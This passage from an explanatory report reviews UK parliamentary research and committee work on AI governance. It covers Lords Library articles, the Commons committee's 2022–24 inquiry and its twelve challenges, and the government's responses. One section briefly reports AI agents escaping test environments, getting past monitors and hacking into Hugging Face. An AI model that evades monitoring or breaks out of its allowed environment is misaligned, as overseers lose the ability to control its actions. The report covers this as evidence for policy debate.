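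The article on human relationships has a similar weakness. The House of Lords Library (2026) wrote it for a debate that the Archbishop of Canterbury opened on 5 June, the day after Holmes's question. The Library says plainly that evidence on how AI companions affect relationships is limited. Of the eight footnotes in the section on those effects, six cite one or both of the same two papers. The Library tells readers that Kim Malfacini, who wrote one of those papers, works for OpenAI.

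The article also lists as a key point that companionship was the least common use of generative AI in the UK in 2025 but the most common in the US. The UK claim comes from an Ofcom survey in which 12% of users said they treated AI as a friend or someone to talk to, and the US claim comes from a Harvard Business Review ranking of uses. The contrast may be due as much to how the two sources measured use as to any difference between the countries, so a peer should look at both before repeating it.

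### Claims about what AI can do

The January article states that "AI systems are currently not capable of undermining human control" and that experts agree on this. Its footnote cites the International AI Safety Report and an October 2025 update from the same project. The update was already three months old when peers met for the debate. Claims about current AI capabilities are only as recent as their sources, so this one describes systems as of October 2025 at the latest.

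The Library qualified the statement by quoting the safety report's observation that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the relevant abilities. It also cited a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute, published on 18 December 2025, that some of the capabilities needed to evade control were improving. Peers had to read the whole passage, not just its first sentence, to get a fair picture for the time.

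Less than a year later, the first sentence is out of date. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee. When told to escape from simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor more often than earlier ones had. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in the summer had escaped from a real test environment. This evidence does not show that AI systems can permanently escape human control, and the models in the institute's tests were following instructions. But peers can no longer cite the Library to support a claim that experts agree AI cannot undermine human control.

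Forecasts also go out of date. The July 2023 paper, which the January article still recommends, includes a 2021 estimate from the consultancy PwC that about 7% of UK jobs could face a high probability of automation within five years. That period ended in 2026, so anyone using the figure now should check it against what has happened to jobs since 2021.

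## Taking evidence and making recommendations: the AI governance inquiry of 2022 to 2024

The Lords Library could quote Liz Kendall on AI legislation because a select committee, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had asked her about it. The committee had earlier spent 19 months inquiring into how the UK should govern AI.

The committee launched the inquiry on 20 October 2022. It published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August 2023 and a final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May 2024. Only the government's second response came out in 2025, the year a footnote in Bennett's article on POST gives for the inquiry.

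### From call for evidence to final report

The committee began by asking for written evidence on how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and what the government was proposing. Its inquiry page gives a deadline of 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many submissions therefore predate ChatGPT, which made AI a mainstream political subject, although the committee accepted some evidence later. The list of published submissions had 103 entries at the interim stage and 112 by the end. Lord Clement-Jones, who cited the interim report in the debate on Lord Holmes's bill, had submitted one of them with Coran Darling, a lawyer.

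Members questioned 24 people between January and May 2023, including AI researchers, company executives, a science teacher and the head of the actors' union Equity. The hearings let them compare conflicting accounts. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police said the force had used live facial recognition six times that year, with four correct alerts and no false ones. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the software, said it became biased against black people when set to accept weaker matches, though he believed the police did not use those settings. A day earlier, the campaign group Big Brother Watch had published a report saying the force had often used such settings, including in 2017 and 2018.

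The committee printed all three accounts in its interim report without deciding between them. POST or either Library could have summarised the dispute just as well, but none of them could have made the police answer questions about it in public.

After the interim report, the committee heard from nine more people, all from regulators or government. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) covers a hearing held within a week of the AI Safety Summit that November. Members asked more than 100 questions of a senior official and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. When the final report appeared, the committee's oral evidence from academics, companies and campaigners was at least a year old, while its oral evidence from regulators and government was more recent. Members also visited Boston, Washington and Brussels during the inquiry.

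The committee agreed the final report on 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election. Five of its eleven members attended, all of them Conservatives. Eight had attended the meeting that agreed the interim report, including three from Labour. The minutes record no dissent at either meeting, and opposition members had taken part in the hearings.

### The twelve challenges

The interim report is best known for its list of twelve "challenges of AI governance", which the committee said the government's approach should address. It kept the list in the final report and suggested an answer to each challenge, calling the answers a "starter for ten". The committee numbered the challenges without grouping them, so the groups below are only a guide.

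| Group | Challenge | Problem | Committee's suggestion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals | Bias | AI can repeat unfair patterns in its training data | Independent testing before use, and published figures on bias |
| | Privacy | AI can identify people and use their data in ways the public does not want | Detailed guidance from regulators, backed by sanctions |
| | Misrepresentation | People can fake someone's voice, image or opinions | A crime of making sexual deepfakes, and penalties for platforms slow to remove election fakes |
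| Control of the technology | Access to data | Few organisations hold the largest datasets | A possible National Data Bank of anonymised public data |
| | Access to compute | Few organisations can afford enough computing power | A feasibility study for a National Compute Cluster |
| | Open source | Sharing code helps scrutiny and competition, but also misuse | A market with both open and closed models |
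| Responsibility | Black box | Some systems cannot explain their results | Testing of outputs, since full explanation may be impossible |
| | Liability | It may be unclear who should answer for harm | Guidance on existing law, and legislation where appropriate |
| Work and ownership | Copyright | Developers train models on other people's work | A licensing system and a settlement for past infringements |
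| | Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | A review of AI's effects on skills and employment |
| International and extreme risks | International coordination | Countries are taking different approaches | Cooperation on safety without a global governance regime |
| | Existential risk | Some people think AI threatens human life | National security bodies to lead, with the AI Safety Institute's support |

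The committee changed its view of some of these challenges between the two reports. In 2023 Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told members that it was "a counsel of despair" to suggest that future AI systems would inevitably be black boxes. In 2024 the committee accepted that some models would remain unexplainable and told regulators to prioritise testing the models' outputs. It also went from describing governance as necessarily "an international undertaking" to doubting that a global regime was realistic or desirable.

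Both reports are now poor guides to what AI can do. In 2023, before agentic AI became common, the committee said that people should not see AI as creating machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". In 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, the committee's MPs interpreted a debate among experts and thought that the government's description of existential risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared to be accurate.

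### From an AI bill to readiness to legislate

In August 2023 the committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. Ministers had already said in a White Paper that they expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the government's AI principles. The speech would open the last session before a general election. If the government did not legislate in that session, members thought a new law was unlikely before late 2025, and they worried that the EU's AI Act might have become the standard that others followed by then.

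The government replied on 16 November 2023, after a King's Speech that contained no AI bill. According to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, ministers agreed with the twelve challenges and pointed to work already under way, including a central team to monitor AI risks, but did not want to legislate before learning more about AI's capabilities and risks. In December Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told the committee that "every Government will have to legislate eventually", but that there was not enough time to pass a bill before the election.

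In February 2024, the UK Government went a little further in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the White Paper consultation. The government made the case for future binding requirements on developers of highly capable models, and said it would legislate if voluntary measures and existing powers could not deal with the risks.

The committee's final position was very close to this. It said the next government should "stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation" if regulators' work, existing law and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. The final report does not explain why the committee had stopped asking for an immediate bill. Parliament had run out of time to pass one before the election, but the committee could still have asked the next government to introduce one immediately.

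The committee added a way to hold ministers to their own test. It asked the government to give more detail on what would trigger legislation, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and then to tell Parliament every quarter whether those criteria had been met. Some of its other proposals, including compulsory reporting on bias, would probably have needed new law anyway, so the committee was asking for more than its main recommendation on legislation suggests.

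The government, by then Labour, responded on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. Burges Salmon, a law firm, says that ministers replied to all 62 recommendations, although some of the 62 items on the committee's list are conclusions that call for no action. The committee had asked the government only to be ready to legislate, but two summaries, SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) and A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), say that the government agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was required.

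Lord Leong promised binding regulation on Labour's behalf in the Lords 18 days before the committee's final report came out, so the committee should not be credited with Labour's commitment. The promised law has not been passed. SCL reports that ministers said they would consult shortly on rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. In June 2026, Lord Tarassenko was still asking for the institute to become an independent statutory body.

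### Regulators' powers, coordination and money

The government's approach depended on existing regulators, and the final report looks closely at whether they could do the job.

The first concern was the regulators' powers. In 2023 the committee had asked for a "gap analysis", a review of whether regulators had the powers and resources to apply the government's principles. Ministers agreed to this in February 2024, and the committee's chair, Greg Clark, responded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. The agreement is probably the clearest example of the government doing what the inquiry had asked, although the White Paper had already listed some gap analysis among central government's tasks. It came too late for Parliament to change any regulator's powers before the election, so the committee asked the next government to publish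 the results and introduce any legislation found to be necessary.

Coordination was harder because one use of AI can fall under several regulators, which may confuse businesses, consumers and the regulators themselves. The government planned a steering committee of officials and regulators to share knowledge. The select committee wanted this body to issue guidance and, "where necessary, direction", while respecting regulators' independence, but did not explain how a body that included government representatives could do both. Lord Holmes's AI Authority would have done a similar job as a separate organisation.

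The committee called the government's £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". Split equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish their plans for AI, it would have come to about £714,000 each. The committee pointed out that each share was around 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, though that comparison is little help in judging how much a regulator needs to spend.

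Ofcom's evidence is more useful. Its chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, said that the Treasury had capped Ofcom's budget in cash terms for years and that Ofcom would need new resources to do more on AI. Ofcom has an obvious interest in a bigger budget, and it was one of four regulators that told the committee they were well placed to respond to AI. But the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an advisory body, had also heard from regulators that tight finances were limiting their work on AI. The select committee recommended more money and suggested that the government consider a levy on industry.

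The government's answer in January 2025 included a new Regulatory Innovation Office, which SCL says would help regulators update their rules, approve products faster and work together. SCL mentions no extra funding for regulators, but its summary is short and could have left it out.

In April 2024 the news outlet Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the AI Safety Institute test a model before release, although companies had agreed at the 2023 summit to work with governments on such tests. The committee used its right to a government reply to ask ministers which models the institute had tested and what it had found, and to ask them to name any developer that had refused access. A research service could have reported the story but could not have required the government to respond.

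### What the research services contributed

The final report lists Ethan Attwood, a POST fellow, among the committee's ten current staff, while the interim report lists no fellow. Bennett cites the inquiry as an example of POST placing PhD students with committee teams. Fellowships last about three months, so Attwood was probably there for only a small part of the inquiry, and the staff list does not describe his work. His placement is good evidence that POST lent the committee a researcher, but not that POST shaped its recommendations.

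The committee's interim and final reports rarely cite POST or the two Libraries. None of the interim report's 202 footnotes cites a paper from any of them. One of the final report's 294 footnotes cites POST's *AI in policing and security*, from April 2021, beside a short explanation of predictive policing, but none appears to cite a Library paper. The final report also does not cite POSTnote 708, which POST had published on the same subject four months earlier. Three of its footnotes cite Lords committees' work on regulators and large language models.

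According to Bennett, committees mainly use POST briefings for facts and figures to support their conclusions. The published work of this inquiry shows no such use. Bennett also says that committees use the briefings to choose subjects for inquiries. Footnotes would not show that use, or the confidential questions that committee staff ask POST.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Trades Union Congress, Liberty and Google DeepMind all contributed to both POSTnote 708 and the committee's inquiry, so a concern that appears in both the POSTnote and the committee's report may have come from the same source. The committee did add to what POST had gathered on regulators' resources, because Ofcom gave evidence in person and POST names no regulator among its contributors.

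### Committee work since 2024

A new Science, Innovation and Technology Committee formed after the election. It questioned Kendall, a minister, at a single hearing in December 2025, which did not update the advice from 2024.

The 2026 reports from the Joint Committee on Human Rights and the business committee are now better sources for what MPs and peers want the government to do. The human rights committee wants an AI bill without waiting for the existing approach to prove insufficient. The business committee has also taken up AI and the workforce. The government's reply to that committee's *Guardrails for growth* is due by about 18 January 2027.
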